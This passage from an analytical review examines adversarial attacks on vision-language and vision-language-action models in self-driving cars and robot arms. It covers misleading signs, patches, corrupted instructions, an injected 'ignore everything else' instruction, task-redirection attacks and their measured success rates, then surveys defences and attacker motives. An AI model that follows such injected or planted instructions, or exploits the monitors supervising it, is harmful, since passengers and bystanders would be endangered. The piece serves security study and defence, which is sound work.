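Chang and colleagues call this problem "trust boundary confusion". In ordinary software, a user's commands arrive by a different path from outside data, so a programmer can treat them differently. A camera has no such separation. In their example, a sign that tells a car to turn right may direct traffic around a roadblock, point to a car park the passenger has no interest in, or send the car off a cliff. The words are the same in all three cases, and nothing in the pixels reliably identifies who put the sign up.

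They therefore classify a sign by the result of following it. A sign is helpful if the resulting plan satisfies the safety constraints, even if the plan departs from the user's instruction. It is misleading if the plan breaks those constraints or departs from what the user wanted without good reason. This is a sensible way to score an experiment, but a vehicle has to predict the result before it acts, and if it could always do that, it would have little need to rely on the sign.

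A standard defence against adversarial examples keeps a model's answer stable when pixels change slightly, so it doesn't help when the model reads an attacker's sign correctly. Removing all text from the picture would stop the attack, but the car would also miss real warnings and the signs that road workers hold up. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation.

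However, misplaced trust doesn't explain why the same word can fail in one set of colours and succeed in another, since a person who could read both signs would have no reason to trust one more than the other. Burbano and colleagues found that wording mattered more than colour across their tests, but in the landing task with GPT-4o the full search raised success from 25.5% to 72.8%. Colour probably accounts for only part of that rise, because the lower figure seems to cover every phrase on the list and the higher one only the phrase the search selected. An attacker who tries colours until one works is exploiting a quirk of the model as well as its tendency to follow signs.

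In CHAI, the sign on the roof and the text on the decoy car make false claims about the world rather than giving orders. A person might believe them too, at least from a distance. Checking an instruction's authority wouldn't help much against a false claim. The drone would have to compare the claim with what else it can see, and for the decoy car it may have little other evidence.

### Patches and faint patterns

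Attackers can also use patterns that people can't read. Burbano and colleagues tried this for comparison in the landing task, with full access to an open model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the attack's success rate from 0% to only 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. They think the model's step-by-step reasoning makes it harder to force a particular final answer. But the comparison was weak because it covered only one model and one task, and Bailey and colleagues had already got far better results from small patches on an earlier version of LLaVA.

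Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report much stronger patches. They attacked three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. A patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian at a crossing, and a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right into a barrier. The search for effective patches used only the models' answers and rewarded any answer close in meaning to the target sentence. The table shows the share of frames in which each model gave the attacker's chosen recommendation at the crossing.

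| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

These attacks transferred between models more often than images that dictate an exact reply, which have mostly failed on a second model, but they also had an easier goal. The attacker only needed the model to give one of a few driving recommendations, in any wording. A patch that makes a pedestrian less noticeable could push several models towards the same wrong advice.

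Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to similar vision encoders in Dolphins and LeapVAD, but their results only weakly support this. The patch made for LeapVAD worked better on OmniDrive, which has a different type of encoder, than on Dolphins. It also worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself.

The size of the effect also needs explaining, because the patch on the bus shelter was only about 5% to 7% as wide as the picture when the car had to decide. For a square patch, that is less than 1% of the picture's area. The team measured how often the models gave bad advice with no patch, but the transfer tables omit that rate, so it isn't clear how much of each figure the patch caused. An ordinary advertisement in the same place would have been a useful control. Although the paper describes its tests as closed-loop, the models' advice didn't steer the car. The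 team recorded each approach and scored the advice on frames half a second apart.

A newer attack on driving videos has a different measurement problem. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, used one model to compute faint changes to the videos, then tested them on three others. On one set of videos, they report success rates of 71% for Video-LLaVA, 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% for Dolphins, the only one of the three built for driving. They counted an attack as successful if the model's new description of the scene shared few enough words with the original. But a description can change its wording and keep its meaning. The paper gives "slow down" and "reduce speed" as two ways to express the same instruction, and they share no words. Some of the counted successes could therefore be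 changes in wording alone. The attack also didn't aim to produce a chosen description or driving action.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a language-based driving model, SimLingo, in a closed loop. It scores the attack by how much of the route the car completes and how many driving offences it commits. These scores measure harm better than a change in the model's wording does, but the attacker still only tries to make the car drive badly.

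### Corrupted text and planned paths

A VLA model that explains itself might seem to give an attacker a second way in, by changing the explanation and letting the path follow. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, studied this with Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two driving models from the chip company Nvidia. The models take camera input v and a text instruction t, and put out written reasoning r and a path τ:

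(r, τ) = f(v, t)

The attacker could not see inside the model or change the pictures. The attack used odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters to change how the instruction was written, but not its intended meaning. A faulty speech recogniser in a car might produce text like this without any attacker.

In the closed-loop test, the team drove 50 simulated clips and used a new random corruption each time the software called the model. They measured how much further the car strayed from the recorded path than it did with clean text:

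e = d(o′, o*) − d(o⁰, o*)

Here o* is the recorded position, o⁰ the car's position in the run with clean text, o′ its position in the run with corrupted text, and d the distance between two positions. An attack succeeded if the average of e stayed above a threshold for long enough. Attacks succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1 had roughly three or four more collisions in clips where an attack succeeded.

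This is a serious weakness in reliability, but it isn't control, because a large enough deviation in any direction counted. The corruptions were also random rather than chosen to cause harm. Subtracting the clean run's error removes some of the simulator's natural variation, but a second clean run might also stray further than the first. Scoring repeated clean runs the same way would show how often that happens.

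An attempt to control Alpamayo 1 more deliberately, with clear, well-formed malicious instructions, mostly failed. The model's average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres with these instructions, compared with 0.93 metres with neutral text, so its driving was if anything slightly better. Its reasoning and its path were also only loosely connected. Corrupted text often changed the explanation without moving the path much, and sometimes moved the path a long way while barely changing the explanation. An attacker who could dictate this model's explanation might therefore gain little control over the car.

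Other models do follow text that reaches their prompt. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted an instruction to ignore everything else and give a meaningless reply, and found that this could override both the pictures and the model's reasoning. In the paper's scenario, the instruction arrives through a compromised app, a voice command or navigation software. Alpamayo may resist such instructions because its training ties its output so closely to driving, but this is only a guess, since the two papers used different instructions and measures.

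Teymoorianfard and colleagues also cite TRAP, an attack on robot arms in which changing the model's intermediate reasoning did influence its actions. That attack used patches and full access to the model. Controlling the model's reasoning text probably gives an attacker more control over movement in some designs than in others.

### Robots that take instructions

A robot arm has more possible outputs than a car that can only stop or go. If an arm has seven controls with 256 settings each, a single movement carries 56 bits. Teymoorianfard and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones, Robey and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, as evidence that text attacks can make such robots behave unsafely. But an attacker who could trigger any single movement might still be unable to make the robot carry out a chosen task, which takes many movements in the right order.

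*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Earlier attacks fixed the target movements in advance and altered the robot's view until the model matched them. But the altered view also changes the robot's first movements, so the arm soon reaches positions where the planned movements no longer work. The model can then match its targets almost perfectly and still fail at the attacker's task. For example, if the hand is five centimetres to the left of where the attacker expected, closing the gripper at the planned moment grasps nothing.

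The TRACO method runs the attacked robot, observes the positions it actually reaches and calculates new targets from them. This reportedly made redirection more successful across several models and simulated settings. Relying on targets recorded in advance may also have limited the attack that used painted lines to hijack a simulated car at a junction, since it searched for lines that would reproduce prerecorded steering angles.

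*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also treats a robot's whole course of behaviour as the target. Some of the earlier attacks it cites had simpler aims, such as freezing the robot. Redirecting a robot to a different task comes closest to dictating a series of actions, so it best supports the claim that newer designs give attackers more choice. Attackers still cannot make the robot do whatever task they choose, and the evidence from Ye and colleagues comes from simulation.

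### Which vehicles use these models

VLA models are now used outside research. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began a full rollout of its second-generation VLA system to its cars on 22 September 2026, according to *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (Aya, 2026). In November the company introduced a way to run the model on Orin-X chips as well, according to *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (Sia, 2026). Ling and colleagues' earlier observation that vision-language models serve mainly as auxiliary components in cars may therefore not hold for VLA models.

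The same technology runs XPENG's robotaxis. The company has a permit to test them on roads in Guangzhou with no safety driver at the wheel, according to *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. *小鹏汽车 CEO 何小鹏：自动驾驶下半场将出现三个重大变化，以及三个核心指标* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, reports that the robotaxis had completed more than 2,000 internal test orders by August. XPENG aims to carry passengers without a safety driver in 2027.

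A vision-language-action (VLA) model may turn camera images into steering without producing a sentence in between. In a November release, XPENG (2026) describes a new three-layer architecture in which its current VLA model is the fast layer, interpreting the surroundings and turning them into actions in real time. A slower layer above it plans with vision and language. A sign like CHAI's might have no effect on the fast layer if that layer doesn't treat written words as instructions. It might still work on the slower layer if that layer does treat them as instructions and can change the car's task. The release doesn't establish how either layer treats written words or whether the slower one can change the task.

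It is also unclear what could overrule the model. The bottom layer coordinates the car's hardware and reports back on whether it can act safely, but the release doesn't describe it as an independent check on the path. Il Messaggero's *Xpeng presenta l’architettura Turing Physical AI e svela il robot umanoide IRON* mentions AEX, a system still in development that is meant to prevent collisions in every direction. People can take over the robotaxis remotely, but only if somebody notices the problem in time. In cars with driver assistance, the driver is still supposed to step in. XPENG may well have other protections that these accounts leave out.

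The company reports that accident claims in China have fallen by 13.93% since it introduced the model. That figure covers ordinary traffic, so it is weak evidence of how the cars would respond to a deliberate attack.

Researchers have tested attacks on the sign recognition and lane keeping of production cars. No one appears to have published a test of a misleading sign, patch or corrupted instruction on a production car that drives with a VLA model, although carmakers may have run such tests privately.

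## Whether defences keep pace

If defences improve as fast as attacks, the danger won't necessarily grow. The fifth step in the argument for escalation is the assumption that they don't. Engineers can pursue three aims: making the model robust, detecting an attack before the vehicle acts on it, and limiting the harm a fooled model can cause. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a vehicle may be hard to crash even if its model is easy to fool.

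### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to make a model robust. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, credits Mądry and colleagues with writing it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The inner part is the attacker's usual problem of finding the worst allowed change to each image. The outer part is the defender's problem of adjusting the parameters θ to keep the average loss over the training images low despite those changes. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images with a few steps of projected gradient descent and updating the model on the results. Each attack step needs its own gradient, so ten steps make training take roughly eleven times as much computation.

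*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each of three collections of photographs. Two of these, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
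|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The defence does offer protection, since an ordinary model's accuracy typically falls to near zero under attacks of this strength. But on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A car sees far more ordinary signs than attacked ones, so a defence that reduces accuracy this much could easily cause more accidents than it prevents.

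The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. A more basic limitation is that the figures cover only faint changes to every pixel and are therefore weak evidence of how well defences handle stickers or printed signs. They also count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so they don't measure how often an attacker could choose the label.

### A guarantee against patches

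A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. *PatchCleanser* (2021) offers one against patches that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the picture and checks whether the label changes.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to photographs of German road signs. In one version, each picture is 32 pixels square and the attacker may replace any 5-by-5 block, which is 2.4% of the picture. The defence uses a grid of 36 overlapping square masks, each 9 pixels wide, with a new mask starting every 5 pixels, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is placed. For example, if a patch spans columns 12 to 16, the masks that span columns 10 to 18 cover its full width, and the same holds for its height.

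To certify a picture, the team covers the unaltered version with each mask and each pair of masks, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. If the classifier labels them all correctly, no patch of that size can change the defence's answer.

The proof starts with an attacker who adds a patch to a certified picture. Call the mask that covers the patch m*. The defence first labels the picture under each mask separately. Because m* hides the patch, the label under m* is correct, so if all 36 labels agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask whose label is in the minority and adds every other mask in turn. It accepts a minority label only if adding a second mask never changes it. A wrong label fails this test because adding m* hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes, because the label under m* stays correct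 whichever second mask is added. If no minority label passes, the defence gives the majority label, which must then be correct.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of this procedure, but it applies only to pictures that pass all 666 checks. With an ordinary network called ResNet-50, only 4.8% of the signs passed. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, and without them a 30 looks like an 80. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks, which raised the share that passed to 60.0%. Training can't raise it indefinitely, because some pairs of masks may hide everything that distinguishes two signs.

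With the defence on, the retrained network correctly labelled 93.7% of unaltered signs and 85.7% of signs with the adversarial patches the team tried. Those patches targeted the undefended network. An attacker who took the defence into account might lower the second figure, but not below 60.0% on the same test pictures.

All of this concerns one square patch added digitally to a picture of a sign. The stickers that made a stop sign read as a speed limit in 2017 were several separate pieces, so the proof wouldn't cover them. The engineers also have to decide in advance how large a patch to expect. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method with the same requirement. It needs one round of masking instead of two and certifies up to 13.4 percentage points more pictures than PatchCleanser. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that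 PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly without an attack and certifies 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture.

Researchers have extended these guarantees, but not very far beyond classification. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers classifiers that give a picture several labels. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among a model's top few. *MRCert* (2026) deals with pictures that an attacker may already have patched. This matters for driving because the 666 checks require an unaltered picture and its correct label, which a moving car does not have.

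None of these methods certifies open-ended outputs such as sentences or driving paths. The PatchCleanser proof depends on labels matching exactly, but two correct descriptions of a street can use different words. Covering part of the scene can also change the right answer, since a car should plan differently if it can't see a pedestrian. A guarantee for open-ended outputs would first need a definition of which outputs are equally safe.

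### When attackers know about the defence

Most defences have no proof that they work, so the evidence for them is only as good as the attacks their designers tried. Many have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient too flat or erratic for an ordinary attack to follow but leaves the model's errors in place. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had this problem naturally. An attacker can get round it by using a different search method or by transferring an attack from another model.

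Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to expose such failures. They re-tested more than 50 defended models and, according to *Auto-ART*, found in most cases that the original papers had overestimated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, also masked gradients under some settings. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to each defence, so a model that withstands it may still fail against an attack designed for that model's defence. Researchers have since found that many language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection also did well in their original tests but badly against attackers who adapted.

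Attackers have an advantage because they act second. A carmaker has to choose a defence and install it in thousands of vehicles, and an attacker can then buy one of the vehicles and study the defence.

### Detecting an attack

A detector looks for signs that somebody has altered the input, without changing the model. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one for vision-language models that drive. A separate network tries to reconstruct the camera picture block by block. Large errors in one area suggest a patch, which the software covers in grey. Errors across the whole picture suggest a faint pattern, so the software adds words to the prompt to try to redirect the model's attention.

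The team tested this on Dolphins, a driving model, using four strengths of an existing attack. Scores run from 0 to 100. The patch figures are another language model's grades, and the whole-picture figures average such grades with measures of accuracy and wording.

| Test | Pattern over the whole picture: undefended | Defended | Patch: undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.0 | 46.8 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
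| Weakest attack | 45.5 | 45.7 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| Strongest attack | 40.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 53.6 |

The defence raised the score by an average of 1.06 points in the whole-picture tests and 3.83 in the patch tests, counting all levels, including the one with no attack. The abstract reports an improvement of 4.89%, which is the sum of these two averages, though they come from different tests. The defence seems to help against patches. In the whole-picture tests, it raised the score more when there was no attack (1.8 points) than at any attack strength, so most of the gain in those tests probably isn't protection. The detector scored 73.94% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

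Peng and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but other researchers had designed it without reference to NutVLM. An attack adapted to the detector would also be designed to keep the reconstruction errors small, and Peng and colleagues don't report testing one. Speed is also a problem, because the whole system processed only 0.44 frames a second on a graphics card. At that rate, a car at 30 mph would travel about 30 metres per frame. The prompt correction adds little to the delay, since the system processed only 0.46 frames a second without it.

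Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. The detector uses a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It compares each picture, and three slightly changed copies, with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food. It then condenses the scores into 43 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the picture as adversarial or not.

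The measure of success is ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen attacked picture than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Same kind of attack as in training | 91.0% to 99.95% |
| Other kinds of attack | 90.1% to 99.8% |
| Attacks that take the detector into account, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% on average |
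| Attacks that take the detector into account, STL-10 (another collection of small photographs) | 83.8% on average |

Four older detectors averaged between 64.8% and 75.2% in the adaptive test, so the newer detector's 79.3% is progress. But that score means it rates a clean picture as more suspicious than an attacked one in about a fifth of comparisons. Without an adaptive attacker, one version caught 92.85% of attacked pictures while raising false alarms on 5% of clean ones. On a camera that records 20 frames a second, a 5% rate would mean about one false alarm every second. The tests used small photographs and no driving scenes. This kind of detector might also miss a plainly printed sign, which may not be statistically odd.

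A car also needs a safe way to respond when its detector goes off. If it always pulls over, anyone who can trigger the detector can stop the car. This is a limited form of control, but it may be easy to get.

### More than one sensor

Sensor fusion, which combines data from sensors such as a camera and lidar, makes attacks harder because paint that misleads a camera usually has little effect on how long a laser pulse takes to return. If one trick hid an obstacle from the camera 90% of the time and another independently hid it from the lidar 30% of the time, both sensors would miss it only 27% of the time.

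How much this helps depends on how the vehicle settles disagreements between its sensors. The table assumes that an attacker can fool each sensor 30% of the time, independently of the others.

| The car brakes if | Hiding a real obstacle works | Creating a false obstacle works |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects something | 9% | 51% |
| Both of two sensors detect something | 51% | 9% |
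| At least two of three sensors detect something | 22% | 22% |

With two sensors, a rule that makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real obstacle also makes it easier to create a false one. Three sensors resist both attacks better than one does, but the third sensor costs money.

However, the sensors may not fail independently, as Cao and colleagues showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). Both sensors respond to an object's shape, so the team computed shapes for objects such as traffic cones that neither sensor's software would detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the team had full access to the models, and a simulated car running an industrial driving system hit the object every time. The team confirmed the effect with 3D-printed objects and real sensors. A year later, the Duke researchers' false lidar points also fooled some fusion designs. An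 attacker who understands how the sensors are combined can therefore sometimes fool both at once, but needs more equipment or knowledge than a sticker attack requires.

Fusion also can't check everything. Lidar can confirm that there is a board beside the road, but it can't easily verify that the words on it are true.

### Signs that a car has to obey

Developers can try to train a chatbot to treat text from a web page as information and never as a command. Carmakers can't use this defence for a self-driving car's camera images, because the car has to obey real detour signs, even new ones that no map shows.

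A car could look for evidence that a sign is genuine, such as a standard shape, a sensible position, or cones and workers nearby. An attacker can copy most of these. A record of roadworks from the highway authority would be harder to fake, but it may be out of date or missing.

Another approach is to restrict what any text can do. A sign might make the car slow down, stop or take another legal road, but never ignore an obstacle. This rule would have blocked the CHAI sign that made a model drive on towards an obstacle, and would still let the car follow a real detour. It would also reduce the attacker's control. If text can trigger only three of a car's eight possible manoeuvres, the attacker has about 1.6 bits of control instead of three bits.

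The difficulty is that real signs sometimes permit things that would otherwise be dangerous. At roadworks, a worker's sign may send cars into the oncoming lane, and a car that refused would block the road. If the rule has an exception for roadworks, an attacker can imitate roadworks. Some forged signs would fool a careful driver too, and it seems unreasonable to expect a car to detect those. A more realistic aim is for the car to reject signs that a careful driver would reject.

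### Building around a model that can fail

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that developers should plan for models that attackers can still exploit. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, states that, as far as it knows, no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task has ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Even KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, was not robust, although Go is a game about resisting an opponent. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

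The essay's subjective odds, which date from March 2023, are 20% that researchers solve the problem before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they solve it afterwards and 35% that they never do. "Solved" means only that attackers can't in practice cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI also gives a reason for optimism. People broke one cipher after another for decades, yet the encryption standard adopted in 2001 is still believed to be secure, so a long record of failed defences doesn't prove that a good one is impossible.

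FAR.AI worries mainly about a powerful AI exploiting the weaker systems that supervise it. Its remedy comes from ordinary computer security, where engineers limit a program's privileges so that a flaw in it does less damage. In its toy example, training gives a car a small reward for reaching its destination, a larger one for circling the block when it sees certain stickers, and a heavy penalty for crashing. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passenger's time, but the crash penalty would still protect the passenger's life.

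Safety engineers would reach a similar design from a more hopeful starting point. Brakes, tyres and sensors all fail sometimes, and a vehicle can be acceptably safe anyway if other parts contain the failure. The same could be true of a driving model. For instance, a simple monitor could allow a speed v only if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where d is the measured clear distance ahead, t the delay before braking and a the braking rate. With 30 metres clear, a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is about 36 mph, whatever the model recommends. Engineers can check a rule this short far more thoroughly than they can check a neural network. Some of the attacks on vehicles failed for comparable reasons, as when a GPS rule overruled the steering or the car remembered a sign it had already seen.

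The monitor has limits too. An attacker who can alter the lidar's measurements can alter d. Braking can be dangerous, for instance in front of a lorry on a motorway. Keeping a safe distance also does not prevent a car from driving through a red light.

The two views diverge over the red light. Both put a small trusted part around an untrusted model, but they differ on how small and simple that part can be. A short rule based on distance and speed can keep a car from hitting a solid object. Stopping for a light or following a road worker's directions requires recognising what they mean, and current systems generally need a learned model for that. A second learned model could check the first, but FAR.AI points out that adversarial examples often transfer between models, so the two may fail together. Defences are more likely to keep pace where a car only has to avoid hitting things than where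 it has to interpret a sign.

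## Whether anyone would use such an attack

Weak defences are dangerous only if someone has a reason to exploit them. The sixth step in the argument for escalation is that someone would choose an adversarial example over a simpler way to get the same result.

### A bag over the stop sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that anyone would use such an attack in the field's best-known scenario, making self-driving cars run a stop sign. An attacker can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. None of this takes knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign over works against every model, in any light and from any angle. An adversarial pattern takes expertise and may fail on a real system, as most did in later tests on commercial cars. A car that has the sign on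 its map might stop even if the sign is gone, but then it would also stop if a pattern hid the sign.

In other popular scenarios, the attacker also has a better option than an adversarial example. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, so the driver would do better to obscure the plate from people too. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the image of the cheque shows a different amount. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* adds the case of a medical scan altered to change a diagnosis. Anyone with enough access to do that undetected could more easily change the patient's record.

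Spammers and malware writers attack these systems all the time, and people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters. Gilmer and colleagues did not dispute this, but they complained that researchers had concentrated on tiny changes to an input, which real attackers seldom have a reason to prefer.

We can write the attacker's choice as an expected payoff:

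payoff = s·V − c − q·F

Here s is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, c is the cost, q is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. Putting a bag over a sign is likely to work and costs almost nothing. To be worth using instead, an adversarial pattern has to offer a more valuable result or a lower risk of getting caught.

### What phishers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers with a clear financial motive. Phishing pages imitate a real company's website to steal passwords, and one security company uses image classifiers to detect them. In July 2022, its detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The team went through 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples to examine closely. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages),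 blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

However, the sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A very good adversarial example would make it classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have looked at it. The team also acknowledged that it could not tell for certain how a given page was made. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

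*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that evasion attacks do occur, though less often than ordinary security incidents. This is compatible with the lack of evidence that attackers use gradients, because evasion also includes methods that don't need them, such as blurring a logo. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for this claim.

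Phishing is also a poor guide to some of the people who might attack a vehicle. Phishers need cheap methods because they attack in bulk and most attempts earn nothing. A government or terrorist group might spend far more on one valuable target.

### What people have done to robotaxis

In 2023, a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel disabled empty Cruise and Waymo robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on each car's bonnet (Stumpf, 2023, *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). Waymo called this vandalism.

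A person can have the same effect by standing close to the car. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes while shouting at its three passengers for "giving money to a robot". The car drove off only when he had moved far enough away. In Los Angeles, a man climbed onto a Waymo, tore out parts and stopped traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*.

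The most persistent case is in Denver, where police and Waymo link one man to at least 30 attacks since September 2026. He boxed the cars in with orange cones and threw eggs at them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Cleaning had cost about $2,000 by late November. The district attorney's office at first saw no crime because the eggs had done no lasting damage, but it later began collecting evidence of damage. In the payoff formula, c was the price of the cones and eggs, and F was initially close to zero.

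In about 2017, a science writer in MIT Technology Review predicted that unemployed drivers and bored teenagers would dazzle driverless cars with laser pointers. The Denver man drove a car from a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease, but nobody has identified him, so his motive is unknown. The forecast may have been broadly right about hostility, but it overestimated the equipment people would need.

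These methods let an attacker control only whether the car moves. But placing a cone on the bonnet worked on two companies' cars without access to their software, and researchers have found it difficult to do the same with computed patterns. The cone probably doesn't count as an adversarial example, because the designers presumably want a car to stay still when there is an object on its bonnet.

None of these reports describes a computed pattern. But they are news stories, not a systematic record, so they can't establish that nobody has used one in traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues checked more systematically in August 2022 by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, and they found no evidence that adversarial examples had caused any real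 incident. That search covered every kind of AI system and is now four years old.

Even if a current search found no reports of attacks, rare ones could still have happened. A crash caused by a hidden pattern could look like an ordinary perception error. If only one attack in twenty came to light, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten attacks did. A lack of reports would be better evidence against frequent attacks, especially since robotaxis record what their cameras see and a company could find the pattern after a crash. It would be weak evidence about the future, however, because the first online shops had no malicious attackers either, as the writer in MIT Technology Review pointed out.

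### Reasons to prefer a pattern

An adversarial pattern might still be worth the trouble. One design may work on a whole fleet, people may not notice it, the attacker may be able to choose the moment and the victim, and a chosen outcome may be worth more than a crash. Only the last of these reasons requires the attacker to control what the system does rather than just disrupt it.

Cars that run the same software probably share the same weaknesses, so an attacker could design one pattern and reuse it at a hundred junctions. This is a weaker reason to use a pattern than it sounds, because a bag over the sign needs no design work and works on every make of car. The company can also update all its cars once it discovers the pattern, and Raff and colleagues note that even routine retraining can shorten an attack's useful life.

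Reusing a pattern becomes a real advantage if the attacker doesn't have to visit each place, for instance by showing the pattern on many advertising screens. Two accidents suggest how disruptive a shared failure could be. Many Waymos stopped in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and others ran out of battery in heavy traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks, according to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). The stranded cars added to gridlock that lasted for hours. A pattern that affects one company's cars but not human drivers might also appeal to someone who wants to damage that company.

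Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Lasting longer can make up for poor reliability. Suppose that 20 driverless cars pass a junction each day. A covered sign that always works but gets repaired after a day affects 20 cars. A pattern that works on 10% of approaches and stays up for 60 days affects 120. The pattern can stay up even if people notice it, as long as they take it for graffiti or advertising. Deniability is more doubtful, because each car the pattern fools may also have recorded a picture of it.

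Timing can matter a great deal. In March 2026, a Waymo stopped across a road in Austin and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). An attacker could try to cause the same delay on purpose, though nothing suggests that anyone had attacked this car. A printed pattern is badly suited to this, since it affects every vulnerable car that passes. A projector would let the attacker choose the moment and stay at a distance, but someone willing to be seen could stand in front of the car instead.

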